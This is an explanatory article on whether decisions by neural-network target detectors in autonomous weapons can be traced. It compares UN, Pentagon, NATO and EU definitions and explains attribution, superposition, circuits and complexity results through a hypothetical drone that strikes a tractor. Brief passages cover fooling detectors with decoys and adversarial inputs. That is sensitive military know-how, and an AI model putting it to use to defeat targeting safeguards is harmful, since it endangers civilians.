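# Traceability of neural network decisions in autonomous weapons

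## Neural networks in weapons that choose their own targets

An autonomous weapon system identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. A growing number of these weapons use a neural network to recognise targets. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. If such a weapon hits the wrong thing, an investigator, a commander or a court may want to know why it chose that target. Traceability, in the broadest sense, is the ability to follow a decision back to what produced it, such as an order, a setting, a batch of training pictures or a calculation inside the network.

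The definition above follows a text that government experts have been negotiating at the United Nations. The *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can find a target, choose it and attack it "without intervention by a human operator". In the version of 18 December 2025, the experts' agreement on this wording is provisional. Under the text, a weapon still counts if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. So a drone set to attack any armoured vehicle in a certain area is autonomous, because its crew chose only the category of target and the drone selects the individual vehicle. A weapon also counts if, on a given occasion, it only damages objects and kills nobody.

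Software that recommends targets to people falls outside this description. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists two examples, the American Project Maven and the Israeli Lavender, among command systems. Such software can heavily influence a lethal decision, but a person still decides whether to strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues prefer a different category, which covers any military system that cannot work without machine learning and that contributes to decisions about lethal force, even if only by giving advice. It leaves out the Harpy, an Israeli drone of the late 1980s that homes in on radar transmitters. The Harpy picks its target without an operator, but its tracking functions are simple and its behaviour is predictable. The trained network makes decisions hard to trace,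 so the weapons that matter most here are the ones both definitions cover.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target to crash into, may switch mid-mission between needing a human to authorise the attack and letting its software carry out the attack alone.

### How far such weapons were in use by late 2026

In June 2025 an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, titled a survey of Russian and Ukrainian drones *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025). The evidence that AI is being used on the battlefield has grown since then, though much of it comes from people with a stake in the war or in the product.

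The case that drew the most attention was a reported use of autonomous drones in Ukraine in 2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that Ukraine had sent ten quadcopters to the front that year with a "Terminator mode" switched on. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), the drones had no link to an operator and sent back no video. People learned the result only when piloted drones later flew over the area and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". The claim, which surfaced in June 2026, rests on Kokhanovskyy's word, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, as Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes. Ukraine's official position is that it fields no system able to select and engage targets by itself. If the account is right,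 it describes a one-off test and does not show how the drones told a soldier from anyone else.

A Russian drone flying without an operator killed three people in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). On 2 December 2026, jet-powered Russian drones struck Kyiv in daylight and killed nine people. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that jamming had cut off both satellite navigation and radio control, which left the drones to find targets with their on-board systems (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically*, 2026). He cited the scattered pattern of the strikes as the sign of autonomous guidance. This evidence is suggestive but weak, since drones that had lost their way might scatter too. *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska,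 2026) offers some support, reporting that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, and that the guidance runs on cheap parts such as a single-board computer costing about $100.

Drones that take over only the last part of the flight are much more common, at least on the Ukrainian side. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* describes a trial in which seven companies each had to fly a drone two kilometres, pick up a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six passed by hitting the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. The ministry says that its forces use more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems for strikes, and that successful AI-guided strikes rose tenfold within a single year. It also insists that a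 human still decides to strike. If so, a person has intervened in the selection, and the drone is not autonomous in the sense of the UN text. But a drone that can find a vehicle and follow it to impact already has most of the technology it needs to attack one that nobody has approved. Ukraine has gone further against other drones. Ukranews' *Interceptor drones that autonomously shoot down Shahed scaled up in Ukraine* reports an announcement by the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, that interceptors had destroyed attack drones in autonomous mode.

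### What a neural network is

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour frame 640 pixels wide and 640 high holds 640 × 640 × 3 = 1,228,800 of them, because each pixel has one number for red, one for green and one for blue. A neural network is a long calculation that turns these numbers into a much shorter list, such as the places in the picture that seem to contain a vehicle.

The calculation repeats one small operation a great many times. A unit in the network takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the results together with one more constant, the bias. It then passes the sum through a non-linear function. A common choice is to replace any negative sum with zero:

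a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is the bias. The result, a, is the unit's activation, the number it produces for a particular input. For example, a unit might have weights 1.5, −0.8 and 2.0 and a bias of 0.1. If its inputs are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, the sum is 0.30 − 0.72 + 1.00 + 0.10 = 0.68, so the activation is also 0.68. If the third input drops to zero, the sum becomes −0.32 and the activation is 0.

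Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The cut-off at zero is essential because it makes the network non-linear. A weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum, so without some non-linear step a hundred layers could do no more than one. The cut-off lets a later unit respond to a combination of features that would not activate it separately. Networks for images usually apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a pattern produces much the same response wherever it appears.

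The weights come from training. People gather pictures, draw a box around each object of interest and label it: armoured vehicle, truck, car. The network starts with random weights, so its first answers are worthless. For each picture, a formula called the loss measures how far the answer was from the label. If s is the score that the network gave to the correct class, a typical loss is −ln(s). For a picture of an armoured vehicle, a score of 0.30 for that class gives a loss of about 1.20, and a score of 0.90 gives about 0.11. The training software then works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. After many passes through many thousands of pictures, the scores on the training set are mostly good. Developers then normally freeze the weights and load them onto the drone.

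No one writes the rule that the network follows. Engineers choose the pictures, the labels, the arrangement of layers and the loss, but they don't specify that an armoured vehicle has tracks and a turret. The finished file contains only weights, a few million of them for a small network. Training adjusts these weights to reflect whatever regularity in the pictures lowers the loss. That may be the turret, or it may equally be churned mud, if most of the armoured vehicles in the training pictures stood in mud. This is one reason why performance can drop sharply in places unlike those in the training data. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that such drops sometimes result from differences that a person would expect to be irrelevant.

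### From camera frame to attack

The network in a weapon of this kind is usually a detector, which finds objects in sensor data and gives each one a class and a score. Developers want it to distinguish between types of vehicle. The news site WhoWhatWhy, for example, describes a Ukrainian system that can tell a truck, a decoy and a tank apart.

Suppose a crew sends a drone to attack armoured vehicles in farmland behind the front. Real designs differ in the details, but the order of events in this example is typical.

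1. **Camera frame.** The camera takes a picture, and ordinary code resizes it and adjusts the brightness.
2. **Detector.** The network processes the frame and proposes a large number of boxes, each of which might contain an object. This step is learned. Ordinary code then throws away boxes that overlap too much, so that one object does not count as five.
3. **Class and score.** For each box the network produces one raw number per class, and a fixed formula squeezes that number into the range from 0 to 1. One box, at the edge of a field, has a raw number of 0.895 for "armoured vehicle". The formula, 1/(1 + e^−0.895), turns this into a score of 0.71. The raw number is learned, and the formula is code.
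4. **Tracking.** The software compares the box with those in earlier frames, looking at how far they overlap and where a moving object ought to have got to, and links them as one object. This is usually code, though some trackers add a second network that compares how the objects look.
5. **Threshold.** The score has to reach 0.60, and 0.71 does. The comparison takes one line of code. The 0.60 is a number that a person picked, normally after trials.
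6. **Mission limits.** Code checks the object's position, the time and the number of attacks so far against limits that people set before launch.
7. **Attack.** The drone steers so as to keep the box in the centre of its view until it hits. Guidance of this sort is mostly code.

The object was a tractor.

The detector's score tends to be higher for things that resemble its training examples. A score of 0.71 would mean that 71 out of 100 such objects are armoured vehicles only if someone had compared the detector's scores with what the objects actually were, on pictures like the ones this drone was taking, and found that they matched.

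Any threshold is a tradeoff between striking the wrong objects and missing real targets. At 0.75 the drone would have spared the tractor, but it would also have flown past every real armoured vehicle with a score of 0.71. Mission limits apply even when the detector is wrong. The GGE on LAWS lists limits on the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of engagements. Amir (2026) reports in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that a Swedish drone relied on a human-drawn map when it picked and struck its own target. However, a boundary on a map does not stop a drone from mistakenly striking a tractor inside it.

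Apart from the score, the decision to attack follows a rule that a programmer could check in minutes. The weapon attacks if the class is "armoured vehicle", the score is at least 0.60 and the object lies within the limits. Separating the score from the rule is a design choice. Some developers of self-driving cars train one network to go directly from camera pictures to steering, and a weapon designed that way might have no separate score or threshold to inspect.

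An investigator who arrives at the burnt-out tractor would want to know at least the following:

- What did the camera record in the last seconds, and does any copy survive?
- Which version of the network was on board, and had anyone tested that version?
- Did the tractor itself get the 0.71, or did the tracker start on a real armoured vehicle and slip across to the tractor?
- Did the detector have a class for tractors at all? How many tractors were there in the training pictures, and what labels did they carry?
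- What in the picture pushed the score up: the shape of the tractor, something it was towing, its shadow, the mud?
- Would the score have stayed above 0.60 from another angle, or without the trailer?
- Who settled on 0.60, and what results did they have in front of them?
- Who drew the boundaries of the mission, and did they know that farmers were still working there?

Files and witnesses can answer several of these questions, if the files exist and the witnesses talk. Finding out what pushed the score up, however, requires examining the arithmetic that produced the 0.71 from the frame. Even a small detector performs billions of multiplications and additions for a single picture.

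## What it means to trace a decision

A computer can repeat all those multiplications and additions and save every intermediate result. An investigator who had the network and the frame could therefore get a complete account, several billion lines long, of how the network produced the 0.71. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022) calls such an account descriptive. It lists every step the algorithm took, and usually only a programmer can read it. A logical account would also give the reason for each step, and an argumentative one would give the ultimate reasons for the result. Whether the descriptive account alone traces the decision to attack the tractor depends on the definition of traceability, and the definitions in use differ.

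### Rival definitions

The loosest definition comes from the academic debate about NATO's principles for military AI. It calls a process traceable if people can correlate certain outputs with certain inputs. The process is also explainable if people can put that correlation into meaningful words, rather than only numbers. A process is transparent in the strict sense if its owner makes information about it public, and fully transparent if it is both explainable and public. The terms therefore form a chain:

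full transparency ⇒ explainability ⇒ traceability

None of the implications in this chain holds in reverse. Strict transparency is outside the chain, because a ministry could announce that its drone uses a black box and still be unable to explain any of its attacks, and a secret weapon could be explainable to the few people with clearance to examine it.

The billion-line printout easily passes this test, since it connects one frame to one score. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) calls a self-driving system traceable only if an external auditor can follow the causal chain of the whole decision from input to output, and the printout doesn't meet that standard. Nor does any system that relies on a black box. Even a system built entirely from readable parts can fail if it has too many of them for anyone to follow.

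The European Union's expert group on AI used "traceability" in a third sense in 2019. As Kirat and colleagues quote it, the group wanted developers to document the data, the labelling, the algorithms and the system's decisions as well as possible. It recommended traceability as a fallback when nobody can explain why a model produced a particular output. Black boxes, which can never be traceable in Kuznietsov and colleagues' sense, are therefore the systems that most need to be traceable in the expert group's sense. Two governments could both promise traceable weapons and mean incompatible things.

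The expert group's usage is close to an older one in software engineering. An international standard quoted in *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) defines traceability as the degree to which someone can establish a relationship between items such as requirements, parts of a system and tests. A related definition is the degree to which each software element "establishes its reason for existing". A line of hand-written code can meet that definition because a programmer wrote it to satisfy some requirement, whereas a weight in a neural network comes from training and no requirement mentions it. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) nevertheless applies the engineers' approach to what people produce while developing a network. An anonymous reviewer found the attempt interesting but noted that it worked only under rather severe restrictions, which limited its practical use.

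### What the military texts require

The U.S. Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and the third is "Traceable". Its *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* defines this as developing and deploying AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, how it was developed and how it operates. The methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation must be transparent and auditable. These requirements concern what people know and what records they keep, and they do not require anyone to be able to work back from a single attack.

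The Defense Innovation Board drafted the principle, and its 2019 supporting document, *AI Principles*, divides traceability into a development phase and a deployment phase. For development, the board recommended datasheets that record how people collected, cleaned and labelled the data. For deployment, it suggested testing systems with hypothetical cases throughout their working lives, reviewing their behaviour after missions, and logging who used them and for what. It warned that small systems at the front might not have room to store the data these reviews need. The adopted principle mentions none of these deployment measures, and it replaces the board's "technical experts" with "relevant personnel", which could include a drone's crew as well as its engineers.

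It is unclear how much influence the principle has in 2026. Defense One (2026) reported in January that a new Pentagon strategy had a section on responsible AI headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In October, a congressional watchdog found that some of the department's AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow its own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026).

NATO's first AI strategy, from October 2021, includes a principle called "explainability and traceability". Under this principle, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent", including through review methods, sources and procedures, and NATO or its members will verify and validate them. The principle combines two ideas that the academic definition separates, and it defines neither. "Appropriately" sets no minimum, and some readers who want to allow black boxes in weapons have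 suggested that the appropriate level could be zero for certain algorithms.

Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) argue in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* that military models must support "a recorded mapping of inputs that can be traced to actions or recommendations". They expect weapons to act so fast, and operators to trust them so much, that people will be able to analyse most lethal decisions only in hindsight. They doubt that intelligent machines will ever truly explain their actions, and ask instead that a machine be able to reveal the sources from which it learned any particular behaviour, which is a separate and much harder requirement than keeping a log.

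The tractor example shows that a system can satisfy one of these texts without satisfying another. Suppose the manufacturer has complete datasheets and has trained everyone involved, but the drone saved no pictures and blew up. This may well satisfy the Pentagon's principle, but Feldman and colleagues' mapping does not exist. Now suppose the drone sent every frame and score to its base, but its detector was a downloaded file with no recorded history. Then the mapping exists without the Pentagon's documentation. In either case, a ministry that had tested the detector and filed the results could argue that it had complied with NATO's principle.

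Some authors use "traceability" very broadly. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) includes under the term the user's understanding of a result and of how the system reached it, the developers' understanding of the system, accountability for errors, monitoring, auditing and logging. All of these are worth having, but a weapon can have some without the others.

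### Four senses of traceability

People who ask to trace a decision may want four different things: a development record, a replay, an attribution and a mechanism. The investigator would learn something different about the tractor from each. Suppose it was towing a trailer loaded with long irrigation pipes.

A development record documents the data, code, tests and people behind a model. The investigator could use it to learn what the training pictures contained and who chose the threshold. The record might show that the training set included only forty tractors, none of them towing anything. That would make the mistake unsurprising and might be enough to show that somebody was careless. It would not prove that the shortage of tractors caused this particular score of 0.71, because another detector trained on the same pictures might have given a lower score.

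Replay means running the same version of the model on the same recorded input to reproduce its decision. If the detector gives the tractor 0.71 again, the score came from this network and this frame. If it gives 0.34, the investigator has to check for a different version of the weights, damaged memory, or a change in how the drone's software adjusted the picture. A full replay would include the tracker, the threshold and the mission limits, since the cause may lie in any of them. According to research on "decision provenance", looking inside the model is also insufficient in civilian software when a decision passes through many components and several organisations. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) applies this research to a social network's recommendation system.

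Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. The detector's raw number for the tractor was 0.895. An attribution method might divide it up like this:

−1.200 (baseline) + 0.700 (tractor body) + 1.100 (trailer and pipes) + 0.295 (mud) = 0.895

The trailer makes the largest contribution. Subtracting it leaves −0.205, which the detector's formula would turn into a score of 0.45, well below the threshold. But with no trailer in the picture, the body and the mud might contribute different amounts, so the subtraction doesn't show that the drone would have spared the tractor. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against confusing importance with causation, because one can often alter an "important" feature without changing the prediction. To find out whether removing the trailer would have changed the decision, the investigator must run a counterfactual test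 by editing the trailer out of the frame and running the detector again.

Attributions can still be useful. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB describe a scenario in which a submarine's software cannot classify a fishing boat as civilian or military. A heat map laid over the picture shows that the boat's harpoon raised the military score, so the officer can discount the harpoon. But a heat map does not contain the threshold, the model version or the tracker's history. Temel (2026) makes a similar criticism of LIME, a popular attribution method, in *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots*. After experiments with a simulated warehouse robot, Temel argues that LIME scores the features of an input but leaves out the records that investigators need to reconstruct the decision.

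The mechanism is the series of internal steps by which the network turned the frame into the score. An investigator who knew it might report that one group of units responds to a long, thin shape above a boxy body, that in the training pictures this shape was nearly always a gun barrel, and that this time it was a bundle of pipes. This would suggest that the drone may also attack lorries carrying ladders, and that the manufacturer should add pictures of long, harmless loads to the training set. The billion-line printout contains the same steps, but nobody could discover this by reading it. An explanation of the mechanism has to be short enough, and in familiar enough terms, for a person to check.

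The table sorts the definitions by these senses.

| Definition or principle | What it mainly requires | Could a black box meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of outputs with inputs | A pairing of input and output, which a log or a replay can supply | Yes |
| Kuznietsov and colleagues | Mechanism that an outside auditor can follow | No |
| EU expert group | Development record, plus a record of decisions | Yes, and it is a fallback for them |
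| U.S. Department of Defense | Development record and staff who understand the technology | Probably, depending on what understanding is "appropriate" |
| NATO | Unspecified understanding, with reviews and testing | Probably, for the same reason |
| Feldman and colleagues | Recorded inputs linked to actions, the raw material for a replay | Yes |

Only one row rules out black boxes, and it comes from the literature on cars.

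### Hard cases

Suppose developers saved everything needed to replay a network's decision, including the weights, the code and the input frame. The calculation involves no randomness, so each run gives exactly 0.71, but nobody knows why. The decision is fully traceable under the correlation definition but not traceable at all under Kuznietsov and colleagues' definition. An investigator with this copy is still in a stronger position than one without it, because they can experiment on a working network. But they have yet to do those experiments, and repeating the same replay would tell them nothing new.

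The opposite case is a drone with a readable rule and no surviving data. Suppose it attacks anything that is between six and eight metres long, at least 20 degrees warmer than the ground and moving faster than 10 km/h. The drone was destroyed in the attack and had sent nothing back, so although anyone can understand the rule, no one can replay the decision or match this attack to what the sensors measured. Some of those measurements can still be inferred from the rule. Since the drone attacked, its sensors must have registered all three conditions, unless the software malfunctioned. A tractor four and a half metres long is too short, so the drone probably measured the tractor and trailer as a single object. With a neural network, the set of pictures that would have scored at least 0.60 is also fixed in principle, but it is enormous and no one can describe it in a sentence.

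In a third case, two detectors agree on every test and work differently inside. Let T be 1 if the picture shows a turret and 0 if it does not, and let M be 1 for mud and 0 for dry ground. Detector A computes the raw number 2T − 1 and ignores the mud. Detector B computes 2M − 1 and ignores the turret. Every armoured vehicle in the test pictures stands in mud, and every other vehicle stands on dry ground:

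| Picture | T | M | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicle in mud (in the tests) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Lorry on dry ground (in the tests) | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Tractor in mud (not in the tests) | 0 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The two detectors have identical test results and identical correlations between inputs and outputs, but only B attacks the tractor. Records of the tests, however detailed, would not reveal this difference. A single counterfactual test would reveal it by changing the mud and keeping the vehicle the same. Real networks depend on far more than two features, so an investigator may not know which one to change.

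These cases show why the correlation definition is too easy to meet. If "correlate" means matching an output to the input that came with it, any weapon with a working log passes. If it means a statistical association between what is in the picture and what the detector reports, any detector that does better than chance passes. A more demanding reading, from the same academic discussion, is that someone can find the input responsible for an output. But when a drone decides from a camera picture, that input is the whole frame of 1,228,800 numbers, which is what the investigator started with.

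A verbal explanation does not fix the problem, because it can meet the definition of explainability and still be false. The definition requires a meaningful description of the correlation, and "it attacked because the object looked like an armoured vehicle" is meaningful. The same explanation could be given for detector A and detector B, but it would be false for B. The definition does not require faithfulness, which is a match between the explanation and what the network actually computed. Kuznietsov and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own definition of explainability, which says that an explanation may not accurately reflect the causal chain.

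A decision can be traceable in even the strictest sense and still be a bad one. For example, a drone could add up all the numbers in the frame and attack if the total ends in 7. An auditor could follow this decision from beginning to end, replay it and explain it easily, but it is a monstrous way to choose a target. Kuznietsov and colleagues use a separate word, justifiability, for the ability to explain why an output was good. Knowing the mechanism does not make a decision justifiable, but it lets people quickly discover when it isn't. Under the correlation definition, they would know only that each attack followed some frame.

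### Traceability and predictability

People also ask for military AI to be predictable, and sometimes treat this as the same as asking for its decisions to be traceable. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes the demand that an AI system do what people expect from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020) noted "significant ambiguity" about what "predictable" and "understandable" meant for such systems, despite years of debate.

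A weapon can be predictable even if its operators don't understand how it works. Suppose a crew has flown its drone over the same farmland a thousand times, in all weathers, and it has picked out armoured vehicles correctly on 990 of those flights. The crew can predict fairly well how likely the drone is to succeed tomorrow without knowing how its detector works. But they can't predict which flights will go wrong, and the success rate may change when the drone moves to a different region or when farmers start carrying irrigation pipes.

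Conversely, a very simple weapon can be easy to understand and still have effects that are hard to predict. The Harpy homes in on radar transmitters, so the kind of target is predictable. But a crew that launches one over a large area may not know which transmitter will be switched on when the weapon arrives, or what will be next to that transmitter. Afterwards, a record of the signal would make the attack easy to trace.

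The two properties also matter at different times. A commander deciding whether to launch needs to predict what the drone will do with pictures it has not yet taken, while an investigator needs to work back from a decision it has already made. Replay helps the investigator but is almost useless to the commander, because there is no frame to replay before the flight. Knowledge of the mechanism could help both. For example, a commander who knew that the detector mistook pipes for gun barrels could keep the drone away from farms during the irrigation season.

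An enemy who knew the same thing could put pipes on lorries as decoys, or disguise a gun barrel. Feldman and colleagues list "dangerous predictability" among the problems that designers of military AI must solve. A log that stays with the drone's owner creates much less of this danger than a published mechanism, because it records what the drone did without showing what would fool it.

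## Why trained networks resist tracing

An engineer with a copy of the tractor detector can read every weight and activation and still can't say why the tractor scored 0.71. The engineer doesn't know the mechanism that produced the score, and often has no trustworthy attribution for it either. The development record and replay avoid this problem, but they depend on whether somebody kept the right files.

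### Secrecy is a separate problem

People call a weapon a black box for different reasons. A ministry may classify the detector, so that outside investigators can't see it without an order to release the file. An investigator may have the file but need to hire an engineer to read it. Technical opacity means that a skilled engineer with full access still can't find the reason for a decision. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also treat the opacity of targeting models and the spread of military classification rules into universities as separate risks. They warn that opacity makes it harder to notice when a model is failing in unfamiliar terrain.

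The distinction between secrecy and technical opacity matters in practice because a ministry that cites security when it refuses to explain an attack may be unable to explain it.

Making a model public doesn't make its workings clear. Feldman and colleagues pointed out that an enemy could download the large public models that some weapons might be based on and search them for inputs that produce wrong answers. Adapting such a model to military use changes only a small part of it, so the weaknesses would probably survive. The enemy can find them without understanding how the model works, by repeatedly altering a picture and keeping the changes that lower the model's score for the correct answer.

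### Features spread over several units

A network would be easy to read if each unit stood for one feature of the picture, such as a turret or a patch of mud. Some units come close. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) mentions units in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that clearly respond to curves. But a network can also store a feature as a pattern across many units.

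Suppose a layer has two units. A turret adds 0.6 to the first activation and 0.8 to the second, while wheels add 0.8 to the first and −0.6 to the second. A picture with both produces the activations 1.4 and 0.2. Neither number means "turret", but the next layer can still recover the turret by using the turret's own pattern as weights:

0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1.00

An investigator who doesn't know the pattern sees only the numbers 1.4 and 0.2. In a layer without a non-linear function, an engineer could mix the activations in any reversible way and undo the mixing in the next layer's weights. The network would then give the same outputs with different numbers inside. A cut-off at zero makes individual units more significant because it acts on each one separately. According to Elhage and colleagues, this encourages features to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it.

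### Superposition: three features in two units

The turret and wheel patterns are at right angles to each other, so neither interferes with reading the other. Two units have room for only two such patterns. But a network can store more features than it has units if it tolerates some interference between them. Elhage and colleagues call this superposition.

"Toy Models of Superposition" reports that the best arrangement in two dimensions for three equally important and equally rare features is an equilateral triangle, with their patterns 120 degrees apart. For example, the pattern for a turret could be (1, 0), for a trailer (−0.5, 0.87) and for a haystack (−0.5, −0.87). These activations can be negative because the cut-off at zero comes in the next layer.

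| Picture contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 0 | 0 |
| Turret | 1 | 0 |
| Trailer | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Haystack | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Turret and trailer | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Unit 1 responds to all three features and unit 2 to two of them. An activation of −0.5 on unit 1 could come from a trailer or a haystack.

The next layer recovers each feature in the same way as before. If the picture contains only a trailer, the sums are 1 for the trailer and −0.5 for each of the others, and the cut-off turns the negative sums into zero, so the trailer is recovered exactly. If the picture contains a turret and a trailer, each comes out at 0.5, half its proper strength. If all three features are present, their patterns cancel and the activations are the same as for an empty field. Later layers cannot recover the difference unless the information also reaches them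 by another route.

Some states are also ambiguous. The activations 0.5 and 0 could come from a turret at half strength, perhaps because a bank hides part of it, or from a turret at strength 0.8 with a trailer and a haystack at 0.3 each. An investigator with a perfect recording of the activations could not distinguish these two cases.

Training produces this flawed arrangement because collisions are rare if the features are rare. Suppose each of the three features appears independently in 5% of pictures. About 13.5% of pictures then contain exactly one of them, 0.7% contain two, and only about one in 8,000 contains all three. The network can therefore represent a third feature with collisions in fewer than one picture in a hundred. However, the training pictures determine which collisions are rare. In another region, trailers and haystacks might often appear together.

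Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training very small networks on artificial data. One network had to store five features of varying importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. They also trained networks with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were always present, each unit served one feature, but when they were very rare, every unit served many.

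Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results from these toy models carry over to real networks. However, InceptionV1 has more mixed units in its later layers, as the results would predict if those layers represent more complicated and therefore rarer things. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that in similar toy models the more frequent features were better represented, and that most features were either stored almost fully or not at all. If the same holds for detectors, one trained on only forty tractors may have no pattern for "tractor" for an investigator to find.

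Superposition also makes the weights harder to read. An analyst who finds a weight joining a curve unit to a wheel unit can guess that the network builds wheels out of curves, but can't draw any particular conclusion from a weight between two units that each carry a dozen features.

### Interactions and size

Even with a clean unit for every feature, it may be impossible to say how much each one contributed. Suppose a unit computes

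a = max(0, L + B − 1)

where L is 1 if the picture shows a long, thin shape and B is 1 if it shows a boxy body. Either one alone gives an activation of 0, and both together give 1. Removing the irrigation pipes from the tractor picture would lower the activation by 1. Removing the body would also lower it by 1. The two effects add up to 2, although the activation was only 1. Any division of the credit between pipes and body is a convention.

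In a purely additive model, each input has its own effect regardless of the others. In a detector, by contrast, the output of one unit becomes an input to many more, and after several layers the effect of one patch of the picture may depend on nearly everything else in the frame. The 1,228,800 numbers in the frame form about 755 billion pairs, before counting any larger groups.

Size adds to the difficulty. A person reading one line per second would need 95 years to finish a three-billion-line printout. But length alone wouldn't prevent an investigator from tracing a decision. A linear model with one weight for each number in the frame would have more than a million terms, and a computer could rank them in moments. No similar ranking faithfully summarizes a detector, because the importance of each item depends on the others.

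### More than one right answer

Training starts from random weights, so two detectors trained on the same pictures end up with different weights. Both may pass every test and still disagree about a tractor, like the turret detector and the mud detector described earlier. An investigator's findings about one version may therefore be false of the next, including a version that the manufacturer retrained after the accident.

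A single network can also have several correct descriptions. Researchers often look for a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy example with six internal components and two yes/no inputs, labelled here M for mud and T for turret. One component copies T, two copy M, two report whether M and T differ, and the last always gives 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the components are 1, so its output always equals T.

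One circuit contains only the component that copies T. Another contains a component that copies M and one that reports whether M and T differ, which together also give T. Both circuits match the full network on all four possible inputs, and neither contains an unnecessary component, but only the second circuit's description mentions mud. The smaller circuit is the more natural choice, but its size doesn't make it the true cause, because all six components were running when the network made its decision.

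Researchers have met the same problem in large language models. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) says that perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit discovery is that different methods of analysis can yield several distinct circuits for one behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that one method's circuits changed markedly when researchers paraphrased the prompts that defined the behaviour. These findings come from text rather than detectors, but an expert witness who presented one circuit as the reason for an attack would still have to explain why a colleague couldn't find a different one.

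### How hard it is to compute an explanation

Results from computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, suggest that some obstacles to tracing are more basic than a lack of good tools. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares models by how hard it is to answer certain questions about a single decision. It assumes that the questioner has the complete model, so the results do not depend on secrecy.

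A **sufficient reason** is a set of inputs whose values guarantee the decision, whatever the values of the other inputs. A **minimum change** is the smallest number of inputs one would have to alter to get a different decision. A sufficient reason is similar to an attribution but stricter, and a minimum change corresponds to the successful counterfactual test that alters the fewest inputs.

Take a linear model with four yes/no inputs, which attacks if

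2 × turret + 2 × long shape + boxy body + mud ≥ 3

The tractor has no turret, but it has the long shape, the body and the mud, so its total is 4 and the drone attacks. The long shape and the body are a sufficient reason, and so are the long shape and the mud, because each pair adds up to 3, which is enough for an attack. No single input is enough. The minimum change is one input, because removing the long shape lowers the total to 2, which is too low for an attack.

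Barceló and colleagues studied three types of model with yes/no inputs. The first is the decision diagram, a flowchart of questions about the inputs. A decision tree is a decision diagram whose branches never rejoin. The second is the linear model, which compares a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. The third is the multilayer network, which has at least one layer of units between the inputs and the output, with the usual cut-off at zero.

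| Task | Decision diagram | Linear model | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a proposed change alters the decision | Easy | Easy | Easy |
| Find the minimum change | Easy | Easy | NP-complete |
| Check a proposed sufficient reason | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete, even for trees | Easy | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

"Easy" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the model. For an NP-complete problem, a correct answer is quick to confirm once someone has it, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most experts believe that there is none. For a coNP-complete problem, a counterexample is quick to confirm, but there is no known quick way to establish in every case that none exists. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. They would stay difficult even for a computer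 that could answer any NP question in a single step. (Strictly, the two "find" rows classify yes/no versions of the tasks, such as whether altering at most five inputs would be enough.)

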